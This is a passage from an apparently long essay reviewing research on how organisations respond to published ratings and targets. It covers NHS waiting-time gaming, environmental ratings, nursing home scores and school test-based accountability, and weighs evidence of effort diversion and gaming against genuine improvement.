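Decoupling works only as long as nobody checks, and a magazine that collects and publishes results every year removes that protection. *The Discipline of Rankings* (Sauder and Espeland, 2009) makes this argument and describes law schools that could not keep the rankings separate from their daily work. Setting up a committee on excellence that changed nothing would not have raised their rank.

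### When an organisation carries out a policy that doesn't help

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) extended the idea of decoupling from a gap between policy and practice, which Meyer and Rowan had described, to a gap between means and ends. In the second kind, an organisation does what its policy requires, but the activity has little connection with the goal it is supposed to serve. Bromley and Powell argued that this kind had become more common and more consequential. They attributed the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which make it harder to adopt a policy and ignore it.

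Suppose the bus company responds to the headlines with a punctuality charter, but the manager only frames it and hangs it in the lobby. The company then has a new policy but runs its buses as it did before. The only expense is the frame, and the mechanics stay in the depot, so the brakes are as safe as before.

Suppose instead that he takes the charter seriously. He appoints two punctuality officers, makes drivers fill in a form after every delay and spends an hour each week reviewing the forms. Everyone complies, but if most delays come from roadworks, which the company can't control, the buses will be no more punctual. Paying the officers and using the drivers' time will also leave less for other work, possibly at the depot.

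The second case is much closer to effort diversion because the organisation actually moves people and money. Bromley and Powell expect organisations that monitor activities with unclear effects to develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their core goals. A policy that staff ignore can even protect unwatched work, because it satisfies outsiders and takes almost no resources away from that work. An auditor who forces the manager to carry out the charter may therefore make the brakes worse.

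Means–ends decoupling is still different from effort diversion. In means–ends decoupling, the effort does little good even for the goal it is meant to serve. Diverted effort can achieve its new goal while the work it was taken from suffers. The six mechanics who moved to breakdown duty, for example, did make the buses more punctual.

Bromley and Powell based their argument on a review and critique of earlier research. Their claim that the means–ends gap is more widespread is hard to test, because such gaps occur where nobody can easily tell whether an activity works. To test it, a researcher would need a good measure of the goal, and an organisation with that measure could have used it to discover the gap.

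Outside pressure also doesn't determine how an organisation responds. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies facing identical pressures let their practices diverge from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. When units responded without coordinating across the company, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. An outsider therefore can't infer from an unimplemented policy that the company's leaders meant to deceive anyone.

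### Companies with poor environmental ratings

Interviews with people who feel under pressure don't show whether the pressure changes anything outsiders can measure. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) looked for such a change among several hundred companies. The ratings came from KLD Research & Analytics, which advised investors who wanted to hold shares in "socially responsible" companies and avoid irresponsible ones. A poor rating carried no fine, though it might put off some investors. The grades that outside groups now give AI developers carry no fine either.

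Chatterji and Toffel used KLD's decision to rate many more companies to study how ratings affect toxic emissions. The newly rated companies hadn't asked to be rated, and the timing didn't depend on what any one of them had done. Chatterji and Toffel compared later changes in emissions among companies that received a poor first rating with changes among companies that received a better rating or none. Simply comparing companies with good and bad ratings would have been misleading, because companies with bad ratings differ from others in many ways.

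The companies with poor ratings improved more than the others. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain, and the results broadly supported this. This fits the effort model, in which companies' response to scrutiny depends on how much it costs them to improve as well as on the pressure they face.

Part of the improvement could be regression to the mean, if KLD gave poor ratings to companies that had just had an unusually bad year. A later study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) tracked the annual pounds of toxic emissions from companies that KLD added to its list between 2001 and 2004, and from companies that stayed off it. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters rate them*, they found that being rated prompted a response whatever rating the company received. Regression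 to the mean would not produce that pattern, because it would make companies with unusually good records get worse.

Sharkey and Bromley also asked whether companies, including unrated ones, respond to their peers' ratings. If unrated companies do, they are an imperfect comparison group, as Wales and Northern Ireland may have been for England's hospital ratings.

These studies support the link between attention and effort, but they provide little evidence about displacement because toxic emissions are close to what the agency was rating. A company might have paid for cleaner equipment by spending less on staff training or maintenance, and emissions data would not show this. It might equally have found savings that covered the cost.

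Attention can also lead organisations to do less of what is being measured. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) summarises research on some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s. Companies that KLD rated favourably for their charitable giving later gave less. Many shareholders at the time thought a company's only duty was to make money for them, and executives may have worried that public praise for generosity would make them look wasteful. Publicising a measure puts pressure on leaders to raise it only if the people they fear want it to be higher.

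### Does scrutiny make companies hide more?

Companies can also respond to scrutiny with selective disclosure, reporting their relatively harmless environmental impacts and leaving out the damaging ones, which makes them seem open. If scrutiny mainly encourages companies to manage appearances, the most scrutinised companies should do this the most.

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, found the opposite. They followed 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They measured each company's selective disclosure as the share of relevant environmental indicators it disclosed minus the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators covered. For example, a company that reports eight of ten relevant indicators but leaves out the two that account for 70% of its damage has disclosed 80% of the indicators but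 only 30% of the damage, so its selective disclosure is 50 percentage points.

The more environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where companies were more exposed to scrutiny and to global norms about openness. Marquis and colleagues reason that such companies attract attention from campaigners and others who would notice an omission. A heavy polluter that reports only on its office recycling invites questions about its emissions, whereas a software company might not.

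This result counts against the idea that scrutiny always improves the visible part at the expense of the rest. However, the scrutiny in this study was broad, since campaigners could look at everything a company did and compare it with what the company had chosen to report. The newspaper in the bus example looks at only one number and ignores brakes. Marquis and colleagues did not test what happens when outsiders focus on a single indicator, so their findings are compatible with effort diversion in that case.

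Differences between countries could also explain part of the pattern. Countries with active campaigners may also have stricter reporting laws, and heavy polluters may face more of those laws. The study measured how representative the companies' disclosures were, and a company could have become more candid about its emissions without reducing them.

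## What happened when hospitals and nursing homes were judged on published figures?

In 2000 the British government promised to end long waits in England's National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system that provides most of the country's health care. It set maximum waiting times that shortened each year. From 2001 the Department of Health also gave each NHS organisation an annual star rating, which reduced about 50 kinds of targets to a single published score. By the mid-2000s the ratings covered about 600 organisations, including ambulance services and hospital trusts, which run one or more hospitals.

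English hospital managers could lose their jobs if their hospitals did badly on the published figures, and they gained more freedom from central control if their hospitals did well. Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror". The English case therefore shows the effect of published figures when managers' careers depend on them, but it cannot isolate the effect of publicity.

Most of the research concerns three targets:

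- **Non-emergency hospital treatment.** By the end of March 2001, no patient was to wait more than 18 months for admission. The limit then fell in steps to six months by December 2005.
- **Emergency departments.** Hospitals had to treat nearly all patients and then admit, discharge or transfer them within four hours of arrival.
- **Ambulances.** Crews had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes.

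### How far did waits fall?

Reported waits fell quickly. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department. Between April and June 2004, 5.3% did, although more people were using emergency departments.

The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services still reached only 40% of life-threatening calls in time. In 2002–03 the government made the same target a key part of services' star ratings, so missing it now had consequences. After that, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

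Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish ratings of this kind or threaten managers with dismissal. By the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported that almost no patients had waited more than 12 months for non-emergency admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, LSE's account of Bevan's research, reports that funding was broadly similar across the four countries, so extra money alone does not easily explain the gap. Scotland matched England's performance after it, too, strengthened accountability for meeting targets.

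Patient surveys provide a separate check on official emergency waiting times, because hospitals could not edit the answers. In 2002/03, 139 of the 158 acute trusts officially dealt with 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in the survey reported waits that short. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The survey's rise of eight percentage points suggests that waits did get shorter. The remaining gap suggests that the official figures overstated the share of patients dealt with within four hours, although some patients may have misremembered their wait.

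### How hospitals and ambulance services gamed the targets

Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming from audits, inspections, surveys and a parliamentary inquiry. The quality of this evidence varies considerably, and the best comes from the Audit Commission's spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002. The Commission found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of the trusts, and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.

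An earlier investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed incorrect procedures, but others looked deliberate. Five of the nine came to light only after pressure from outsiders. The nine cases show that manipulation happened but not how common it was, because trusts that escaped attention would not be among them.

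If ambulance crews record response times accurately, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Some services instead recorded a spike just before eight minutes and very few responses just after. The Commission for Health Improvement, the health service's inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times.

Services also differed in what they counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%. As a result, some patients in urgent need received lower priority than less serious cases placed in the top category. There were also strong allegations that services had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more patients within eight minutes. This would be effort diversion that left rural patients worse off.

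Hospitals used several tactics to meet waiting-time targets in their emergency departments. In British Medical Association surveys, doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured performance. Inspectors found patients waiting in ambulances queued outside hospitals until the hospitals were confident of seeing them within four hours. This kept ambulances from other emergencies, and Bevan and Hood cite a fatal case. To meet a separate 12-hour limit on trolley waits, some hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. These sources establish that the practices existed, but they don't reliably count the patients affected.

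The clearest harm occurred at the eye clinic described earlier, where incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of delayed follow-up appointments. The true number was probably higher. There is only anecdotal evidence that surgeons avoided high-risk patients once death rates became public.

Bevan and Hood concluded that a significant minority of organisations had gamed the targets, with estimates from 7% to 33% in the studies they cited. They could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or whether gaming had cancelled it out. They also cited research that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care, though this doesn't show that the ratings made critical care worse.

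### Did other hospital care suffer?

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland to study what happened to patients overall, which a list of abuses cannot show. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. Scotland kept a 12-month maximum wait but did not publish hospitals' waiting times or punish managers.

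Propper and colleagues used hospital records from April 1997 to March 2004, leaving out 1999–2000 as a year of transition. As in the example of the two towns' buses, they subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England, a method known as difference-in-differences. The main results were as follows:

| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait for non-emergency treatment | 13 days shorter |
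| Wait exceeded by the slowest tenth of patients | 55 days shorter |
| Wait within which the fastest tenth of patients got treatment | About 1 day longer |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% higher |
| Emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Length of hospital stay | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attack patients | 2.1 percentage points lower |
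| Deaths within 30 days, all emergency admissions | No significant change |

Hospitals treated more patients, and waits shortened across the slower half of the distribution instead of clustering just below the limit. Neither emergency admissions nor lengths of stay fell, which suggests that hospitals did not meet the targets by neglecting emergency patients or sending people home early.

This method cannot separate the effect of the targets from the effects of anything else that changed in England but not in Scotland, so Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within the next three months. When that share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1%. Death rates were not significantly related to this pressure. This supports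 the conclusion that the targets did not increase deaths, but it also casts doubt on whether they caused the fall in deaths relative to Scotland.

The targets counted only patients on an "active" list. A hospital could suspend patients who were not medically ready for treatment or couldn't attend, and remove those who had died or received treatment elsewhere. The same comparison found a less welcome response to the targets, as a one-point rise in pressure increased suspensions by about 2% and removals by about 2.5%. Propper and colleagues thought this was probably better management of the lists, or too limited to affect overall outcomes.

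But their data can't rule out harm, because their measures of quality cover only patients the hospitals treated. A suspended patient may have waited longer in pain, and a removed patient may never have received hospital treatment. The measures would also have missed the harm at the eye clinic, where patients lost their sight but did not die.

Results for very urgent cases were inconclusive. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks fell by about 2% in England relative to Scotland, but the two countries' figures had begun to diverge before the policy started, so Propper and colleagues could not attribute the fall to the targets.

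In a study of 161 English trusts, described by the British health economics organisation OHE, trusts with shorter average waits had more readmissions within 28 days, a possible sign of harm. Nearly full hospitals may have discharged some patients too early to make room for others. But patients at hospitals with shorter waits also reported larger gains in health, which could mean some hospitals met the targets by becoming more efficient, for example through day surgery. Both findings are correlations between hospitals, and hospitals with short waits may differ from the rest in other ways.

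Propper and colleagues suggested three reasons why they found so little damage. Staff widely agreed that long waits were a problem, so the targets may have given them a shared mission. The government announced the stricter limits years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise. The NHS was also receiving more money. The results held after they controlled for resources, but the extra money probably made it easier for hospitals to change their services.

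### The four-hour target in emergency departments

The four-hour target attracted even more suspicion, because a rushed decision about an emergency patient can be fatal. Kelman and Friedman (2007), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for both effort diversion and gaming in data from all 155 English hospital trusts. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of any of the harmful effects that critics had predicted.

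That finding is hard to reconcile with the ambulance queues and cancelled operations, unless those practices were too rare or too brief to show up in data on whole trusts. Every English hospital also faced the target, so there were no English hospitals without it to compare them with.

*Study*, a trade-press summary in Becker's Hospital Review of research on 15 emergency departments, reports similar results for the same years. Admissions, deaths in the department and return visits within a week did not change between 2003 and 2006. Return visits that led to admission rose at first and then fell back. Staff may have initially sent some patients home too early and then learned to avoid it.

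*Understanding Target-driven action in A&E performance using simulation* (Gunal and Pidd, 2009) compared the actual records of two departments with a computer model of how a department would perform under normal activity. The differences showed that staff took special action to meet the target as the deadline approached. The study doesn't establish whether that action helped or hurt patients.

The most detailed evidence on that question comes from *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), which studied 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. It estimated the effect of the four-hour target from the large spike in patients leaving just before four hours, because it had no systematic data from before the target and no group of hospitals without it.

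Gruber and colleagues used a method known as bunching. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left well before or well after the deadline, and used it to estimate how many would have left at each point between 180 and 400 minutes without the deadline. The excess before four hours and the shortfall after it represent patients whom staff dealt with sooner because of the target. The researchers then compared the number of later deaths among patients who left in the hour before the deadline with the number expected for that mix of patients without the target.

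The target shortened visits by 21 minutes on average for patients in this window, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past the deadline. Doctors ordered slightly more tests and admitted about 12% more patients in the hour before the deadline. The extra patients received little additional treatment on the wards, and many seem to have been admitted mainly to meet the deadline. Total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%.

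Deaths within 30 days fell by about 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and deaths within a year fell by 3%. Gruber and colleagues estimated that the policy cost $43,000 for each year of life it saved, assuming that the benefit lasted only one year and there were no further costs.

Either faster care or the extra admissions could have saved these lives. To find out which, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. The target reduced waits most for patients with severe conditions. Their deaths also fell most, even though the target did not increase their admissions more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but the reduction in deaths was about the same. Both results suggest that faster care saved the lives.

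This fits other evidence that long waits are themselves dangerous. Medical Xpress' *5 hour+ emergency care wait before admission linked to heightened death risk* (2022) describes a study of more than five million English patients that associated delays of six to eight hours before admission with one extra death for every 82 patients. A target for emergency waits therefore measures something that matters directly to survival, whereas the number of interviews at an employment office is a poor measure of how many people find jobs.

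The mortality result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours. The hurried patients were similar to the others in age and in the share who arrived by ambulance, but their medical histories were slightly worse. That difference would make the true reduction in deaths larger than the estimate.

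The other assumption is that the deadline did not affect patients who left within three hours. When many patients were close to the deadline, new arrivals with simpler needs did not wait noticeably longer, but those whom Gruber and colleagues expected to stay for three to four hours did, because doctors turned to the patients nearing the deadline. This is direct evidence that doctors diverted effort from some patients to others within the department, although deaths among its patients fell overall.

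Gruber and colleagues measured outcomes only for emergency patients, so their results would not show how cancelled operations or wards crowded with extra admissions affected other patients. They also held staffing and technology constant, so they estimated the effect of the deadline itself rather than of everything hospitals had changed since 2004. By 2011, hospitals that missed the weekly target also paid a fine of $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than double the average payment of $140 for treating a patient. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* notes their caution that the results may not apply where time limits or other conditions differ.

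National averages can also hide serious harm at one hospital. *Lessons from the 4-hour standard in England for Australia* reports that a review of the Mid Staffordshire trust blamed an excessive focus on time targets for a significant increase in deaths and a major outbreak of infection. Although an inquiry into one failing trust can trace how decisions led to harm, it cannot show whether that trust would have failed without the targets, or why other trusts under the same targets did not fail.

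### American nursing homes

In 2002 the US federal government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes on a website called Nursing Home Compare. The scores carried no bonuses or fines, although families might use them to choose a home, so this case is closer to one of publicity alone. The scores covered only some aspects of care, which allowed researchers to check whether homes had neglected the others.

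Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the government began publishing nursing homes' quality scores, the homes improved on the reported aspects of quality and got worse on the unreported ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when tasks compete for effort.

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, studied patients who came to nursing homes for short stays after leaving hospital. Aspects of care that were not publicly reported improved most in homes that had high scores or had improved substantially on the reported measures. In low-scoring homes, they stayed the same or got worse, so publication may have widened the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring homes.

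Two studies of the same programme can reach different conclusions about unreported quality, depending on which unreported measures they use and whether they cover short-stay patients, long-term residents or both. Regular checks for a reported problem may help a nurse notice an unreported one, which makes the two tasks complements. Work on a reported problem may also leave less time to help residents eat, and those tasks are then substitutes.

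An average also depends on the mix of homes. Suppose the number of unreported problems per hundred residents falls by 2 in 60 of 100 homes and rises by 4 in the other 40. The average rises by 0.4, and a researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that unreported care got worse. If another measure shows the same fall in the 60 homes but a rise of only 2 in the other 40, the average falls by 0.4 and unreported care seems to have improved, although 60 homes got better and 40 got worse on both measures.

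Neither conclusion is as secure as the one drawn from comparing England with Scotland. The website eventually covered nursing homes nationwide, which left no similar group of American homes without published scores for comparison. Werner and colleagues' comparison between homes also doesn't show that working on reported care caused the improvement in unreported care, because a capable new manager could have improved both.

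### Paying family doctors for quality

In 2004 the United Kingdom began paying family doctors for meeting a long list of quality indicators, such as controlling blood pressure in patients with heart disease. The payments made up a substantial part of many practices' income, so doctors had a direct financial incentive that the American website did not create.

Doran and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-incentivised Clinical Activities*, followed 42 kinds of care at 148 English practices. The scheme paid for only 23 of the 42. Care had already been improving before 2004, so they projected the earlier trends forward and compared them with what the practices later achieved.

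In the first year, improvement accelerated for 22 of the 23 paid activities. It then levelled off, but by 2006–07 the practices were still ahead of the projected trend on 14 of them. The unpaid activities showed no overall change in the first year, but by 2006–07 they had fallen significantly below their projected trend, a decline that a one-year study would have missed.

Care that earned no incentive payments was still better in 2007 than in 2001, but it had improved less than expected from the earlier trend. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this shortfall. Doran and colleagues described the harm as small. They assumed that the early pace of improvement would have continued, but it might have slowed anyway once practices had made the easiest changes.

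### Weighing the gains against the losses

The table applies the three requirements for showing harmful displacement, one in each column, to the main cases.

| Case | Unwatched work measured | Comparison | Balance of gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English non-emergency waits | Emergency admissions, length of stay and deaths, but not patients taken off the list | Scotland, and English hospitals under less pressure | No clear loss in the outcomes measured |
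| Four-hour emergency target | Treatment, costs and deaths of emergency patients, but not effects on other patients | Estimated outcomes without the deadline | Favourable for emergency patients |
| English eye clinic | Loss of sight after delayed follow-up appointments | No comparison clinic | Benefit to new patients unknown |
| US nursing homes | Selected unreported aspects of care | Mainly the period before publication | Mixed results, with no agreed weights |
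| UK family doctors | 19 unpaid activities | Earlier trends projected forward | Larger gains on paid care at first, small losses on unpaid care |

Even the eye clinic, which did serious damage, does not meet all three requirements. Some new patients may have kept their sight because a doctor saw them sooner, but nobody appears to have counted them. If loss of sight counts equally for everyone, the target did more harm than good at that clinic only if the delays blinded more people than the faster first appointments saved from blindness.

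The favourable result for emergency care, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points in deaths, is about one fewer death for every 250 affected patients over 30 days. The four-hour target could have increased deaths overall in that period only if it led to more than one additional death elsewhere for every 250 of these patients. Cancelled operations and crowded wards could have caused some deaths, but there is no evidence of harm on that scale across England. Pain, disability and late diagnoses are harder to rule out, because the studies that found no damage relied heavily on death rates.

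## What happened when schools were judged on test scores?

In the 1990s, some American states and cities began to rate public schools on their pupils' exam results and to penalise those with poor ratings. Texas set up its system in 1993 and Chicago followed in 1996. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, extended the approach to the whole country. Teachers, like English hospital managers, could lose their jobs over a published figure, so these cases also combine publicity with sanctions.

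The 2002 law required states to test pupils in reading and maths every year in grades three to eight, roughly ages 8 to 14. Each exam had a pass mark, and officials judged a school by the share of its pupils who reached it. A pupil who scored one point above the mark counted the same as one who scored thirty points above. If a school fell short for several years in a row, its district had to provide tutoring and let children transfer to another school. If the school still didn't improve, officials could close it or replace its staff.

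Chicago's earlier policy put pressure on pupils as well as teachers. The district placed a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and could dismiss or reassign the staff if results stayed low. In the first year, 71 elementary schools went on probation. Pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach about the 20th percentile nationally in both reading and maths. Those who failed went to summer school and retook the exam, and those who failed again repeated the year.

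A school under this kind of pressure can take time away from subjects that the exams don't cover. It can concentrate on pupils near the pass mark and neglect those who will pass or fail whatever it does. It can also drill the skills on the exam instead of teaching more broadly, as the teacher does in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.

### Less time for science and social studies

Klein (2007) reports in *Survey* that 44% of 349 school districts reported cutting time from other subjects to focus on reading and maths. Districts that increased time for English or maths did so by 43% on average, according to the Center on Education Policy, the research group that ran the survey. These figures rely on officials' accounts of how a controversial law had changed their schools, and the survey had no comparison group.

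No Child Left Behind applied to every state at once, but it changed little for schools in states that had introduced similar policies years earlier. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2013) compares how far those states and the states new to this kind of accountability departed from their earlier trends after 2002. It uses a federal survey that asked teachers in four school years between 1993–94 and 2007–08 how many hours a week they spent on each subject, so the teachers did not have to judge the law's effects.

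| Subject | Share of core teaching time, 1999–2000 | Estimated change by 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 47.6% | +2.3 percentage points |
| Maths | 26.1% | +1.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Science | 12.5% | −1.7 points |
| Social studies | 13.7% | −1.9 points |

Total teaching time across English, maths, science and social studies did not change significantly. The share spent on English and maths rose by 3.6 percentage points, or about 45 minutes a week, which Dee and colleagues called fairly modest. But science and social studies had little time to begin with, and each lost about a seventh of it. In schools where more than half the pupils qualified for free lunches, social studies lost about a quarter of its time.

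This is good evidence that schools diverted effort, but it doesn't show whether the diversion was harmful. Many parents may have wanted more reading at the expense of social studies. The change would be easier to defend if pupils had become better readers, but earlier research that Dee and colleagues cite found no gain in fourth-grade reading, although reading had received most of the extra time. That research used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal exam with no consequences for schools. It also found that the law raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 59th percentile.

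The law also led districts to spend more. By 2008, they were spending about $570 more per pupil than they otherwise would have, mostly from state and local funds. Dee and Jacob (2010) offered qualified evidence that the gains in achievement were a reasonable return on the money. Teachers may also have seen less absence, lateness and apathy among pupils, but Dee and colleagues found this improvement with only one of the two statistical methods they tried.

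Less teaching time does not necessarily mean less learning. *Under Pressure*, by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, compared very similar schools that faced different risks of failing because their states had different rules. Greater pressure had positive or neutral effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and on their achievement in reading, maths and science. Pupils who read better may learn more from each science lesson. The working paper also reported that untenured teachers in grades with high-stakes exams worked longer hours than their peers.

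This is the best evidence against the view that raising test scores made pupils worse at science. However, every school in the study was subject to the law, so the comparison would miss any harm that affected all of them equally. The results also do not cover social studies, which had lost the most time.

### Checking a gain against another exam

*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared two exams that Chicago pupils took in the same subjects, to find out whether the pupils had learned more or had only become better at one exam. The district used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to decide which pupils moved up a grade and which schools went on probation. The state's own exam had no such consequences, so it was a held-out measure of reading and maths.

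Jacob first checked whether the policy had raised scores on the high-stakes exam. He predicted pupils' scores from their backgrounds, their earlier results and the trend before the policy. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in maths and 0.20 in reading. Scores in other Midwestern cities without such a policy stayed roughly level from 1996 to 2000, and a comparison with those cities gave slightly larger effects.

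The state exam showed no comparable jump. Jacob then looked at the individual questions on the high-stakes exam. In maths, pupils improved most at computation and number concepts, which the exam emphasised, and improved little or not at all at estimation, interpreting data and solving multi-step problems. In reading, they improved most on questions near the end of the exam, which suggests they kept trying for longer. Staff also cheated more, but Jacob reports that this could explain only a very small part of the gains.

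To use this method, a researcher needs scores on both exams from before the pressure began. The researcher then compares the changes in scores rather than their levels, because one exam may be harder than the other. If scores rise by 12 points on the high-stakes exam and by 3 on an equivalent held-out exam, about a quarter of the gain has carried over. Researchers can run the same check on AI models, whose developers may also improve results on one well-known test.

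A gain that doesn't carry over to another exam can still be useful, as when children learn to compute more accurately but the other exam gives computation less weight. Pupils may also have made less effort on an exam that didn't matter to them, which would hide some real learning. A flat score on the other exam does not show that wider learning declined. In Chicago, science and social studies scores also rose, though more slowly than reading and maths scores. Jacob concluded that judging the policy depends largely on how much one values the skills that improved, and on whether one believes that untested skills got worse.

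An exam that no school has a reason to prepare for can also confirm that an improvement is real. The national gain in fourth-grade maths appeared on such an exam, so it is much better evidence of learning than Chicago's rising scores on the Iowa test.

Another way to check whether a score gain reflects lasting learning is to test the same pupils later. *Cramming* (2021) examined a rule that let pupils who had failed an exam retake it shortly afterwards, which gave teachers a strong incentive to teach to the test. The pupils scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on the retake, but only about 30% of that gain, or 0.04 standard deviations, lasted until the following year. Pupils also forget what they learn in ordinary lessons, so cramming may not explain all of the loss.

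Newer international evidence is more favourable to testing. *Testing*, by Bergbauer, Hanushek and Woessmann, used results from PISA, an international exam, for two million students in 59 countries between 2000 and 2015. In countries with low or medium results, more standardised testing was associated with higher achievement, but extra internal reporting and monitoring of teachers was not. PISA is separate from the tests that countries use to judge their own schools, so drilling for a national exam is less likely to explain the pattern. But countries that introduce more testing may also be reforming their schools in other ways.

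American schools have faced less rigid federal requirements since the 2000s. University of Michigan's *Brian Jacob speaks with the Washington Post* (2026) reports that average maths scores for 9- and 13-year-olds were lower in 2025 than ten years earlier. This could mean that the earlier pressure had helped, but the pandemic also disrupted schooling in that decade, and the figures cannot separate the two effects.

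### Which pupils does a pass mark help?

Suppose a teacher has 12 hours for extra tuition, each hour raises one pupil's score by one point, and the pass mark is 60. Four of her pupils score 57 and one scores 30. If she spends three hours on each of the four, all of them pass. If she spends all 12 hours on the weakest pupil, that pupil reaches 42 and still fails. Both plans raise the class's average score by the same amount, but a school that needs a higher pass rate has a strong reason to prefer the first.

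In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago schools after the city's own reforms in 1996 and after the federal law in 2002. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the distribution, but not among the weakest. Pass marks were stricter in some grades and years than in others, which helped them link the gains to where the mark was set. Their results suggest that teachers shifted attention towards pupils close to the pass mark.

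Jacob's data also suggest this targeting, though to a limited extent. Pupils who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below that range, but the differences between schools were larger. In sixth-grade maths, pupils at schools where fewer than 20% had met the national norm gained 0.159 standard deviations more than similar pupils at schools where over 40% had met it. Jacob inferred that schools had responded mainly through school-wide changes. A new curriculum or an hour of test practice, for example, reaches everyone in the class, including pupils with no chance of passing.

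The national evidence is less worrying than Chicago's. Dee and colleagues report that the maths gains under the federal law reached both low- and high-performing pupils. But they also cite studies of individual states and cities that found no benefit, or losses, for pupils far from the pass mark.

Schools can also raise their pass rate by removing weak pupils from the count. In Chicago, teachers could exempt pupils from most standard testing and reporting by placing them in special education. The share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6% before the policy to 13.9% after it. Jacob found the increase substantial and treated it as a strategic response, though some of these children may have needed the extra help. Teachers also held more pupils back in grades that the promotion rule did not cover.

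### Texas pupils as adults

Deming and Jennings (2012) pointed out in *Long-Run Impact of School Accountability On Educational Attainment and Earnings* that neither better scores nor evidence of gaming can show whether pupils are better off. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues therefore used administrative records to follow pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into college and work. Pupils' earnings at 25 could not improve their high school's rating while they were still enrolled, so earnings are a held-out measure that would be very hard to game.

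The effects depended on which rating a school was trying to reach or avoid. Schools at risk of being rated "Low Performing" raised their pupils' scores on the high-stakes exams. Those pupils were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. Pressure to achieve a higher rating had no overall effect on these outcomes, but the lowest-scoring pupils in schools under that pressure suffered large losses in education and earnings.

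One possible explanation is that the easiest way to reach the target differed between the two groups of schools. Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each. One has 32 passes and needs a pass rate of 40% to avoid the bottom rating. The other has 72 passes and needs 80% for a higher rating. Each could reach its target by teaching eight more pupils to pass. If they removed failing pupils from the count instead, the first school would have to remove 20 (32 out of 80 is 40%), but the second only 10 (72 out of 90 is 80%).

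A school that needs a pass rate of *q* must exclude 1/*q* failing pupils to gain as much as it would by teaching one of them to pass. Exclusion is therefore a better substitute for teaching when the required rate is high. A struggling school may have little choice but to teach its weakest pupils, while a school aiming for distinction can exclude a few of them. Jacob cites earlier research showing that schools responded to accountability by classifying more pupils as having special needs. That makes the explanation plausible, but the difference between the two ratings could have other causes. For example, staff who feared the bottom rating may simply have worked harder than staff who hoped for a better one.

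The Texas results are some of the strongest evidence of harm in these studies, because they concern pupils' lives rather than their exam scores. They are also strong evidence that scrutiny can help. In *School testing a mixed bag, study says* (2015), Deming said that policies judging schools on test scores can make children better off, but badly designed ones can harm them. Whether the pressure for higher ratings did more harm than good depends on how much weight one gives the pupils who were already furthest behind.

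### What a pass mark adds to the hospital evidence

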